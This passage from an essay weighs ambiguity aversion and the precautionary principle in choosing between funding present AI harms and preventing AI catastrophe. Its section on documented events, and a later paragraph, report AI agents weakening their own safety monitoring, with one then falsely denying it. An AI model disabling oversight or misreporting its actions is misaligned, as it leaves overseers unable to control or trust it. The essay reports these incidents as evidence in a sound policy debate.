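AlgorithmWatch made the same complaint about the lack of past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons for AI, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but for current technology rather than the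 future systems people fear.

A good theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. But the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a tested model of either.

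That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below ε = 1%, so she would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability of one in a hundred. The question is whether anyone could tell the two apart by their track records.

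1. The forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of the events, and on those the expected difference in their logarithmic scores (a standard measure of accuracy) is also about ε. Over all events the average difference is therefore about ε², or 0.0001.
2. Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, N.
3. For the difference to stand out, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts.

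This calculation assumes that the two people answer different questions, most of them about fairly ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So it may be possible to test people's skill at forecasting rare events in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt whether such skill would carry over to something as unusual as human extinction.

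They suspect the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In their view, this rules out restricting AI development. They think governments should ignore the forecasts, but they don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using them, which would include donors.

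One reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants the state to limit people's freedom must justify the numbers behind the demand. But this principle is about coercion, so it has much less force against spending public money on safety research, and it gives no reason to think the probability is low.

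Governments can't really avoid estimating the risk, either. An official who calls it negligible has made an estimate, but a vague one that is harder to criticise or revise. Defenders of forecasting can add that people predict nearer milestones reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks it checked. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that milestones are a suitable subject for forecasts, and the tournament gives no evidence that accuracy on short-range questions shows whose view of extinction risk is right.

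Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Forecasts of AI catastrophe include whatever precautions each forecaster expects, so a low figure may partly reflect confidence in safety work that somebody still has to pay for. Similarly, if astronomers would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to stop funding them.

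### Disagreement and ignorance

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the probability of AI catastrophe is highly ambiguous. But a wide range of published estimates is an imperfect measure of ambiguity, because it reflects disagreement between people rather than how little each of them knows.

The range of experts' estimates does not measure how much ambiguity each expert faces. If half of a panel were sure that the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and the other half were sure that it is 20%, the range would be wide, but no expert would face any ambiguity and each could simply maximise expected value. If every expert instead answered 5% but considered anything from 0.1% to 20% reasonable, the published range would be zero, although all of them would be very unsure of the probability.

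For some questions, researchers can measure both how uncertain each expert is and how much experts disagree. AI Impacts asked experts when it will be feasible to automate every task or occupation. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the median expert thinks this 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, a 55-year spread that reflects uncertainty about the date. Experts also disagreed with each other, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel for low, middle and high forecasts of quantities such as the share of working hours that AI will assist. Across questions of this type, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%.

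Nobody can split the catastrophe forecasts in this way, because each person gave a single percentage for an event that either happens or doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor note that standard scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of the range they have in mind, which hides the range. The spread of the tournament's forecasts therefore leaves out how uncertain each forecaster was about their own estimate.

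A donor who can't tell which experts to trust has good reason to include their differing estimates in her set of priors. She may want a narrower set than the published range if some of the extremes are noise or come from people who profit from doubt. But she shouldn't take growing agreement as evidence that forecasters know more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to start from the tournament's published medians, which could narrow the range even without new knowledge.

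### Documented events and present harms

Well-documented events can matter mainly as evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reported that by the middle of that month OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A few days later the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These incidents are easy to count, and they are also evidence about whether people could keep control of much more capable systems, but nobody knows how far they should move an estimate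 of 0.12% or 20%.

The size of some present harms is also very uncertain. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). The researchers attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, and name AI as a possible cause. Murphy and colleagues' experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with a trend of 6.8%, but Murphy and colleagues didn't ask them how much of the difference AI would cause. AI could account for almost none of the missing jobs or most of them, so a donor who pays to retrain office workers displaced by AI doesn't know how large the problem is.

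## The view that ambiguity aversion favours known harms

The strongest argument for putting known harms first is that the benefits of programmes against them are less ambiguous than the benefits of work against catastrophe. A donor who pays to retrain office workers may not know how many of them AI has displaced, but she can find out how many of her trainees get jobs. A donor who pays for research into preventing an AI catastrophe will probably never learn what the money achieved. Because the argument compares only the ambiguity of the benefits, it can hold even when the size of the known harms is quite uncertain.

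Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes ambiguity aversion as a reason to be "particularly cautious when taking actions" with ambiguous outcomes, a description that fits this argument.

### Steady increase, insurance and lottery

Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, worked the argument out most clearly. She compares three kinds of programme that a donor could fund with the same small sum:

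- A *steady increase programme* does a small, fixed amount of good. Examples are charities that hand out insecticidal nets against malaria or give cash to poor people.
- *Existential insurance* slightly lowers the probability of something terrible, as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons might.
- An *existential lottery ticket* slightly raises the probability of something wonderful, such as humans settling on Mars.

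None of these examples concerns AI. In the budget example, however, the known-harms programme is a steady increase programme and the catastrophe programme is existential insurance.

Buchak gives the terrible event a value of −100, the wonderful event a value of 100, and the ordinary course of things a value of 0. To isolate the effect of people's attitudes, she makes the programmes equally good on average:

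1. The insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event by e = 0.01. This replaces −100 with 0 in one case out of a hundred, so its expected gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1.
2. The lottery ticket raises the probability of the wonderful event by 0.01, which is also an expected gain of 1.
3. The steady programme adds a little more than 1 in the ordinary course of things and nothing if either extreme event happens, which again averages 1.

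A donor who maximises expected value doesn't mind which of them she funds. Buchak then makes the effect of the insurance ambiguous, so that e could be anything from 0.01 − s to 0.01 + s. The gain now lies between 1 − 100s and 1 + 100s, and the α-maxmin rule, with α as the weight on the worst case, values the insurance at

α(1 − 100s) + (1 − α)(1 + 100s) = 1 − (2α − 1)·100s

If s is 0.005, the insurance is worth 0.5 at worst and 1.5 at best. A donor whose α is 0.75 values it at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75, so she funds the steady programme, which is worth 1. The ranking is the same for any α above one half, and the lottery ticket also ranks below the steady programme if its effect is equally ambiguous. The ambiguity here is in e, the amount by which the insurance lowers the probability of the terrible event, and not in the event's initial probability.

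In the budget example, the probability of catastrophe was ambiguous and the programme removed a known share of it. Suppose instead that the donor knows the probability is 10%, but the share f could be anything from 0 to 4%. The catastrophe programme is still worth 20 units at the midpoint, with a range from 0 to 40. At an α of 0.75 its value drops to 10 units, so the donor funds the known-harms programme if k = 15. She does so whether she judges the total value of the world or the difference she makes, because the expected total without her money is −1,000 under every prior. This version of the argument therefore avoids the objection that a benevolent person shouldn't care about her own contribution as such.

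### When the expected values are not equal

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would reject the assumption that the programmes are equally good on average. At the widest range Buchak allows, s = 0.01, the insurance might do nothing at all. A donor with an α of 0.75 would then value the insurance at half its expected value. If she thought its expected value was ten times that of the steady programme, she would still choose it unless her α was above 0.95. So moderate ambiguity aversion can determine the choice between programmes of similar expected value, but it can't outweigh a very large difference.

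A critic can reply that the large difference comes from probabilities that nobody should trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about forecasts of extinction. The size of the loss is also disputed. Buchak points out that calling such events far worse than a world with poverty and preventable disease depends on a theory of value that adds up what happens to everyone. AlgorithmWatch rejects such addition where basic rights are at stake, doubting that large benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation. That may be a good reason to put discrimination or surveillance first, but it does not depend on ambiguity aversion, since it would apply equally if every probability were known.

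### Attitudes to risk

Buchak shows that ordinary caution about gambling wouldn't lead a donor to the steady programme, even though it is the option most likely to do some good. In her theory, a risk-avoidant person gives the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Such a person ranks existential insurance first, because all of its benefit comes from making the worst outcome less likely, then the steady programme, then the lottery ticket. A person who is drawn to risk has the reverse order.

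So if the programmes have equal expected value, no attitude to risk can put the steady programme first by itself; only ambiguity aversion can. Buchak calls this result surprising, and it is awkward for anyone who defends work on known harms as simply the safe choice.

In a footnote, Buchak allows one exception, for a programme that adds exactly 1 in every outcome, including the terrible one. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would prefer this programme to insurance that leaves the terrible event possible. Buchak doesn't make the attitude sound appealing: "If we might die in a nuclear war, at least we'll all be healthier!"

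A donor can be averse to both ambiguity and risk, and strong risk avoidance can outweigh her ambiguity aversion. Suppose that the terrible and wonderful events each have a probability of 10% if she does nothing. She values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement on that outcome, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Squaring conveniently represents risk avoidance because it shrinks small probabilities the most proportionally.

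1. Doing nothing is worth −100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −18.
2. Insurance that lowers the probability of the terrible event by 0.01 is worth −100 + 0.91² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −16.19, an improvement of 1.81.
3. If the effect could be as small as 0.005 or as large as 0.015, the improvement is 0.90 or 2.72. Putting a weight of 0.75 on the smaller figure gives 1.36.

The same method gives these improvements for all three programmes:

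| Donor's attitude | Steady increase | Insurance | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguity-averse | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Risk-avoidant | 1.00 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

A donor who is averse to both risk and ambiguity funds the insurance here, but she would fund the steady programme if she were less risk-averse. The argument for known harms is therefore strongest for people who strongly dislike unknown probabilities but are not very worried about disasters. Buchak thinks many people have both aversions, and for them the answer depends on which is stronger.

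### Feedback on whether a measure works

Critics of the focus on AI catastrophe seldom mention ambiguity aversion. But some of the reasons they and public officials give have the same structure as the argument about steady programmes, in that they favour actions whose results people can check.

The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), for example, asks for a risk assessment method based on "empirical evidence of harm" and proposes a national database of AI incidents. Companies could report incidents without fear of penalties, and the reports would help policymakers spot patterns and strengthen oversight, in what the guidelines call "a structured feedback loop". If the government changed a rule about deepfakes, it could check whether reports of harmful deepfakes fell. Reports can rise or fall for other reasons, but over several years and several rules the range of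 plausible effects should narrow, which means a smaller s in the terms of the three programmes.

The absence of a catastrophe provides almost no feedback of this kind. Suppose the catastrophe programme either lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9.8% or does nothing, and the donor thinks these equally likely. If no catastrophe happens, her confidence that the programme worked should rise only from 50% to about 50.06%, because that outcome had a probability of 90.2% if the programme worked and 90% if it didn't.

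Defenders of work to prevent AI catastrophe can answer that the earlier steps of their projects can be tested. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister said that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models for harmful capabilities and that companies were using the findings. Researchers can learn fairly quickly whether a safeguard blocks a dangerous request. It is much harder to learn how far better safeguards lower the probability of catastrophe, so relying on such tests reduces the ambiguity a donor faces but does not remove it.

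### Accountability for spending

Feedback also matters because people who spend public money have to justify it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether governments with limited resources should "divert public energy to risks that are impossible to quantify accurately". This comes close to ambiguity aversion, since it objects to the probability being unknown. But the post also argues that any estimate ought to start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. The two points are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can quantify the danger, a starting point of zero needs as much defence as any other number.

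AlgorithmWatch is more concerned with corporate accountability, and argues that AI companies can use research on long-term safety to look responsible while "avoiding accountability for more immediate harms". This argument has some merit, because a company is harder to blame for wasting money when the effect of the spending is ambiguous. If a company promises that its software will stop rejecting qualified tenants because of their race, an outsider can test the software, but no outsider can show that a promise to make extinction less likely through research was empty.

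This gives governments and charities a reason to favour measurable results even when they expect to do slightly less good. The reason is weaker for a donor who spends her own money and answers to nobody. It can also lead officials to fund whatever is easiest to measure. The public may reasonably want officials to answer for the dangers they ignored as well as the money they spent.

### Demands for evidence before regulation

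Governments often say they want evidence before they regulate. The Government of India concluded that the country does not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks". It expects voluntary measures to supply "the evidence base for binding rules" later. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in July that the need for regulation depends partly on the harm and partly on "whether existing measures are effective in addressing those harms". Singapore's test is more useful to a donor because it covers remedies as well as harms.

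Regulators are more comfortable with familiar harms partly because they have better tools for them. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), most harms come with "an entire arsenal of measurements and statistics", whereas with the most advanced AI people can't list everything that might go wrong. In July 2026, Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, similarly called the near-term work of consumer protection and regulation "familiar and critical territory", while the frontier requires governments to respond to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence". However, he warned that the chance to get ahead of the technology would not last, and he didn't conclude that the frontier should wait.

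A demand for evidence doesn't always favour the harms that critics such as AlgorithmWatch have in mind. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it was turning its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks". As examples, it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, some of which could kill enormous numbers of people, but not discrimination or wrongful arrests.

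In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's science and technology director, objected to policies focused on "safety and speculative risks", which he contrasted with AI's "concrete opportunities". He also dismissed concern about equity as an ideological obsession. He wanted laws to protect children and workers, but he mainly argued for adopting AI faster. India's guidelines list loss of control over AI systems among the risks, and the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) says the drafting committee wants mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors to reduce it.

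### Weak evidence as a separate argument

Most critics who would give catastrophe lower priority argue that the evidence for it is weak, which is a different argument from ambiguity aversion. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) urged policymakers and researchers to devote most of their effort to "more urgent AI risks" because human-level AI seemed remote, partly because progress appeared to have slowed. AI's rapid progress since then has weakened this part of the case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more generally that doubts about the likelihood of speculative threats may make it "relatively more attractive to address other causes", such as poverty and global health.

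An expected-value maximiser can accept arguments like these without disliking ambiguity. If she concludes from them that the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the catastrophe programme in the original budget example is worth 2 units, so she funds known harms at k = 15.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasons people give in debates about AI risk, records the familiar objection that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom without past occurrences and known mechanisms. This objection is closer to ambiguity, but it doesn't settle how to treat an event without a probability. Concluding that the money should be spent elsewhere also requires something like ambiguity aversion, or a rule that such events don't count.

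New evidence would also affect the two arguments differently. If experts came to agree that the probability of catastrophe was 20%, critics who had argued that it was low would have to change their minds. An ambiguity-averse donor might not, because she could still have no idea whether the available programmes reduce that probability.

Some critics think that work on known harms is also the best protection against catastrophe. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest danger comes from the people who control AI. According to MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they want researchers to work on "better-understood risks from concrete AI systems" as the best way to avoid the existential one. If a known-harms programme with k = 15 also removed 1% of a 10% danger, it would be worth 25 units, more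 than the catastrophe programme at the midpoint. But the extra 10 units would be about as ambiguous as the benefits of any other work against catastrophe, so a donor who funds known harms because she dislikes ambiguity shouldn't count them in full.

### From a measured harm to a measured benefit

The case for known harms depends on knowing what a programme will achieve, which good statistics about a harm don't guarantee. Noetel reports that the 272 experts rated how severe AI's risks are but not whether anyone can reduce them, and notes that a moderate risk may be very easy to fix while a catastrophic one may be almost impossible to mitigate. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* cites rigorous studies of present harms but says only that researchers have proposed some remedies. AlgorithmWatch itself describes immediate impacts as "harder-to-quantify" than imagined catastrophes.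 Even malaria nets, a standard example of proven charity, prevent a death for between $2,676 and $7,458, according to GiveWell figures cited by Buchak, who mentions reasons to doubt that the benefits are nearly certain. A city might count every wrongful arrest caused by face recognition and still not know whether a ban would prevent such arrests or lead the police to rely more on mistaken eyewitnesses. The inference is sound where somebody has tested the remedy, but otherwise the effect of the known-harms programme is ambiguous too. If its benefit could be anything from 0 to 30 units instead of a certain 15, a donor with an α of 0.75 would value it at 7.5 units, less than the 10 she gives a catastrophe programme that removes between 0 and 4% of a 10% danger.

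## The view that ambiguity aversion favours guarding against catastrophe

An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the priors under which she expects to do badly. If she cares about how well the world goes, those are the priors that make an AI catastrophe likely. Work to prevent catastrophe usually does the most good when catastrophe is likely, so her aversion makes that work more valuable to her. This holds even if she doesn't believe a catastrophe is probable, as long as she thinks it reasonably could be.

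The smooth model shows the shift in weight step by step. Suppose again that the donor in the budget example thinks the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and that her aversion has strength λ = 0.001.

1. Without her money, the expected total is −100 under the first prior and −1,900 under the second.
2. Her φ is about six times as steep at −1,900 as at −100, so a small improvement matters about six times as much to her there.
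3. The two priors therefore count as though their probabilities were 14% and 86%, instead of 50% each.
4. She acts as though the probability of catastrophe were about 16%, although her average estimate is 10%, and she values the catastrophe programme at about 33 units instead of 20.

Maxmin puts all the weight on 19%, which gives the 38 units found earlier. The gain again depends on the programme removing a share of the danger rather than a fixed number of percentage points.

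### The precautionary principle

Similar reasoning in law and politics is called the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) calls this kind of statement the weak version. In the strong version, uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to act. Ambiguity aversion supports something close to the strong version, for the same reason that Anna would pay more to avoid the unknown urn than the known one.

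In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to AI. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the danger of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. They recall what small island states said about climate change in 1991, when the evidence was weaker than it is now: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. But they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and courts and trade tribunals have disagreed about how far the principle applies outside environmental law.

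Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, comes closer to decision theory, calling AI "a prime example" of a technology that regulators should approach by choosing the policy with the best worst case. Tokson, a law professor, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to disregard estimates of extinction risk, that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and climate change. He also says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, but the median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5%.

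### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when this kind of caution is reasonable in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In one of his examples, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used a worst-case rule in his theory of justice:

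1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. He thought climate change met the conditions, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), denied that his principle captures people's intuitions, even in the environmental cases.

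AI seems to meet the first condition at least as well as climate change does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts also supports the case for precaution, whether or not they meant it to. Tokson weakens that case by arguing that experts can estimate the chances that someone builds superhuman AI, that its goals are contrary to ours and that it then wipes us out, and can multiply the results. Their evidence would include present systems' misbehaviour and the species that humans have driven extinct. If he is right, there is less need for a special rule. Sunstein himself thinks total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually name a range, such as 1% to 5%. On a strict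 reading, a range would exclude AI from Gardiner's principle, but the maxmin rule can still be applied to one.

The third condition is the easiest to meet, since few outcomes are less acceptable than extinction. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the American think tank AEI, agrees that the outcomes are highly uncertain, but concludes that some harm is inevitable and that governments should instead write rules for particular uses and look for ways to redress harm when it occurs. That approach may work for a tenant whom software wrongly rejects, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

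The second condition is much harder to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". When precaution means giving up almost nothing, he says, the argument for it is close to trivial, and when it means giving up a great deal, Gardiner's principle no longer applies. He imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would ban it, which seems foolish.

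Sunstein's own test is therefore a matter of degree. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. He defended worst-case reasoning about global warming in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and about disasters more broadly in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He now names AI among the cases where strong protective measures are reasonable, provided that the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

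By this test, a safety budget is easier to defend as a precaution than a ban on advanced AI. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that even large sacrifices could be worthwhile. In its model, a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if she values the distant future nearly as much as the present. She knows the size of the risk, though, so the argument depends on the stakes and doesn't require ambiguity aversion.

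In the budget example, precaution means giving up the 15 or 25 units of good that the known-harms programme would have done, which is small next to a loss of 10,000 units. But the units given up might stand for people whom the police wrongly arrest, and those people would hardly agree that the sacrifice matters little.

### Worst outcomes and worst expected values

Rawls and Gardiner compare the options' worst *outcomes*, whereas the maxmin rule in the budget example compares their worst *expected values*. The two rules can favour different options, as in Buchak's footnote about nuclear war. If k = 25 and a catastrophe happens anyway, the world is worth −10,000 units with the catastrophe programme but −9,975 with the known-harms programme, so a donor who looked only at the worst outcome would fund the known-harms programme.

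So the step from "avoid the worst outcome" to "fund work against AI catastrophe" is valid only for a measure that removes the danger completely, as a permanent and perfectly enforced ban might. Such a measure would also give up the most benefits, so it is the hardest to reconcile with Gardiner's second condition. Defending a programme that only makes catastrophe less likely requires Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, or a milder version of it, instead of Rawls's. Tokson blurs this difference by describing the rule as choosing the best worst-case outcome, but then saying it supports regulation that *reduces* a catastrophic risk.

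### Ambiguity aversion in climate models

Climate economists have put ambiguity aversion into quantitative models of policy, which nobody seems to have done in comparable detail for AI. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012) starts from a disagreement about climate sensitivity, the amount by which the planet eventually warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Published studies use different models, methods and data and give many different probability distributions for it, and climate science has no agreed way to combine those distributions.

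Millner and colleagues treated each distribution as one prior in the smooth model and used the set in DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. They compared preset plans for cutting emissions with business as usual. More ambiguity aversion made the cuts more valuable. The effect was small when economic damage rose gently with temperature, but very large when damage rose steeply at high temperatures. In the steep case, ambiguity aversion mattered as much as a parameter that economists have debated far more, the one that controls both risk aversion and the willingness to shift consumption over time.

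Millner, Dietz and Heal noted in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), an earlier version of the work, that greater ambiguity aversion can lead to more or less abatement (cutting of emissions), depending on the details of the model.

A recent study by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang gives examples of both. It also uses the smooth model, but it calculates the best level of abatement. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, gives these results for a fairly strong aversion to one source of ambiguity at a time:

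| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions, relative to business as usual |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.9% |
| Economic damage from warming | 54.1% |
| Cost of abatement | 48.8% |

Ambiguity about the danger raises the best cut by at most about five percentage points, and ambiguity about the cost of the remedy lowers it by almost three. The decision-maker's beliefs can have a larger effect than either kind of ambiguity. Liu and colleagues found that the best cut can fall sharply, or even to zero, when the decision-maker thinks others overstate the warming or its damage.

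Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, used a different rule, minimax regret. They combined published model components into 100 models, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100. A policy's regret in a given model is how much worse it does than the best policy for that model, and they chose the policy whose largest regret was smallest. That policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that maximises average welfare with all 100 models treated as equally likely.

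They attribute the difference to an asymmetry in regret. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as great. The worst cases combined high emissions with damage that permanently slows economic growth.

But the thirty-year gap may exaggerate the effect of regret aversion. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the smallest *average* regret, and that policy also reaches zero in 2050. Minimising average regret should favour the same policy as maximising average welfare if both calculations use the same units, weights and list of policies. Part of the gap may therefore come from how they measured regret, or from the limited list of policies they compared.

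### From climate policy to AI

The effect of steep damages probably carries over to AI. An AI catastrophe is an extreme case, in which almost all of the loss comes at once, so the expected total is much worse under the pessimistic priors than under the optimistic ones. A spread like that has a strong effect in the smooth model. But a sudden catastrophe is more like a climatic tipping point than a gradual rise in temperature, and Millner and colleagues left out tipping points because the science was not developed enough. They mention that Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger were studying ambiguity about tipping points.

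The size of the climate results doesn't carry over to AI. Researchers estimate climate sensitivity from physical models and measurements, and shared physics limits how far their estimates differ. Priors about AI catastrophe are mostly personal judgments, and in one study the concerned and sceptical groups differed by a factor of more than 150. With a range this wide, the choice of which priors to admit matters more than the choice of decision rule. A donor whose priors all lay between 0.05% and 0.2% would value the catastrophe programme at 0.4 units under maxmin over total value, and no amount of ambiguity aversion would make her fund it at k = 15.

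AI safety also has no unit of risk reduction comparable to a tonne of carbon emissions avoided. Economists disagree about the cost of cutting emissions, but almost all of them agree that cutting emissions reduces warming. It is much less clear that a given research grant makes an AI catastrophe less likely. In Liu and colleagues' model, doubt about the remedy's cost was enough to lower the optimal level of precaution. For AI, doubt about whether the remedy works could have the same effect.

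### Frightening scenarios and dangerous precautions

A common objection is that anyone who can describe a terrible enough scenario can redirect the money of a donor who uses maxmin. Suppose somebody describes another danger, also with a loss of 10,000 units, so vividly that she considers probabilities from 0 to 25% possible. A programme that removes 2% of that danger is now worth 50 units to her, so she funds it instead of the AI programme, which is worth 38. Sunstein makes a similar objection about governments. If a society faces 10 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and tries to eliminate each one, it may spend everything on the first and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. He also observes that earlier writers' favourite examples for worst-case reasoning, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

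The usual reply is that only realistic threats count. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, this seems to be the only point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle agree. Druzin and colleagues cite an international tribunal that asked for "plausible indications of potential risks". The Chamber of Progress, which opposed a Californian AI safety bill, dismissed the threats behind it as speculative fiction. OpenAI has since described agents weakening its safety monitoring, which makes that dismissal harder to maintain and loss of control a realistic concern. Under maxmin, however, the donor's choice still depends on whether their highest reasonable probability is 2% or 30%.

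The smooth model offers a better defence, because it gives little weight to a prior with little support. Suppose the donor thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the new danger has a probability of 25%, and that otherwise it doesn't exist. With λ = 0.001, the programme against it is worth only about 5 units to her, compared with 33 for the AI programme. She can still be very cautious without basing her choice on the most alarming story, provided she can say how credible each prior is.

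A threshold of realism also excludes dangers that nobody has thought of, and some people fear those most. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) deals with them by adding a residual state, which stands for everything the decision-maker could not list. In one version, she should take the safe option if

μ(r)·δ > the risky option's advantage in the states she did list,

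where μ(r) is the weight she gives the residual state and δ is the least by which the safe option would do better there. This states clearly what a believer in unknown dangers has to defend. She must give reasons for the weight, and also for thinking that the surprises would favour the safe option.

That second assumption is often doubtful, because precautions can cause catastrophes too. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse, because it forbids both regulation and inaction. A pause in AI development might leave people without a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic, or give the lead to a less careful developer in another country. Maxmin still gives an answer in such cases if the decision-maker applies it to every option and counts the dangers of restraint. The answer then depends on how high a probability she allows for each kind of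 disaster, so two equally cautious people may reasonably disagree about a pause. This objection applies less to spending on safety research than to a ban, because most safety research doesn't require anyone to give up the technology.

### Futures worse than extinction

The argument for guarding against catastrophe also assumes that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a far worse future, in which ten billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

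| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises the probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion. Giving to the first charity adds about a billion units of expected value, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

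Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person may reach the opposite conclusion. The squaring rule used above for Buchak's three programmes gives this result with his numbers:

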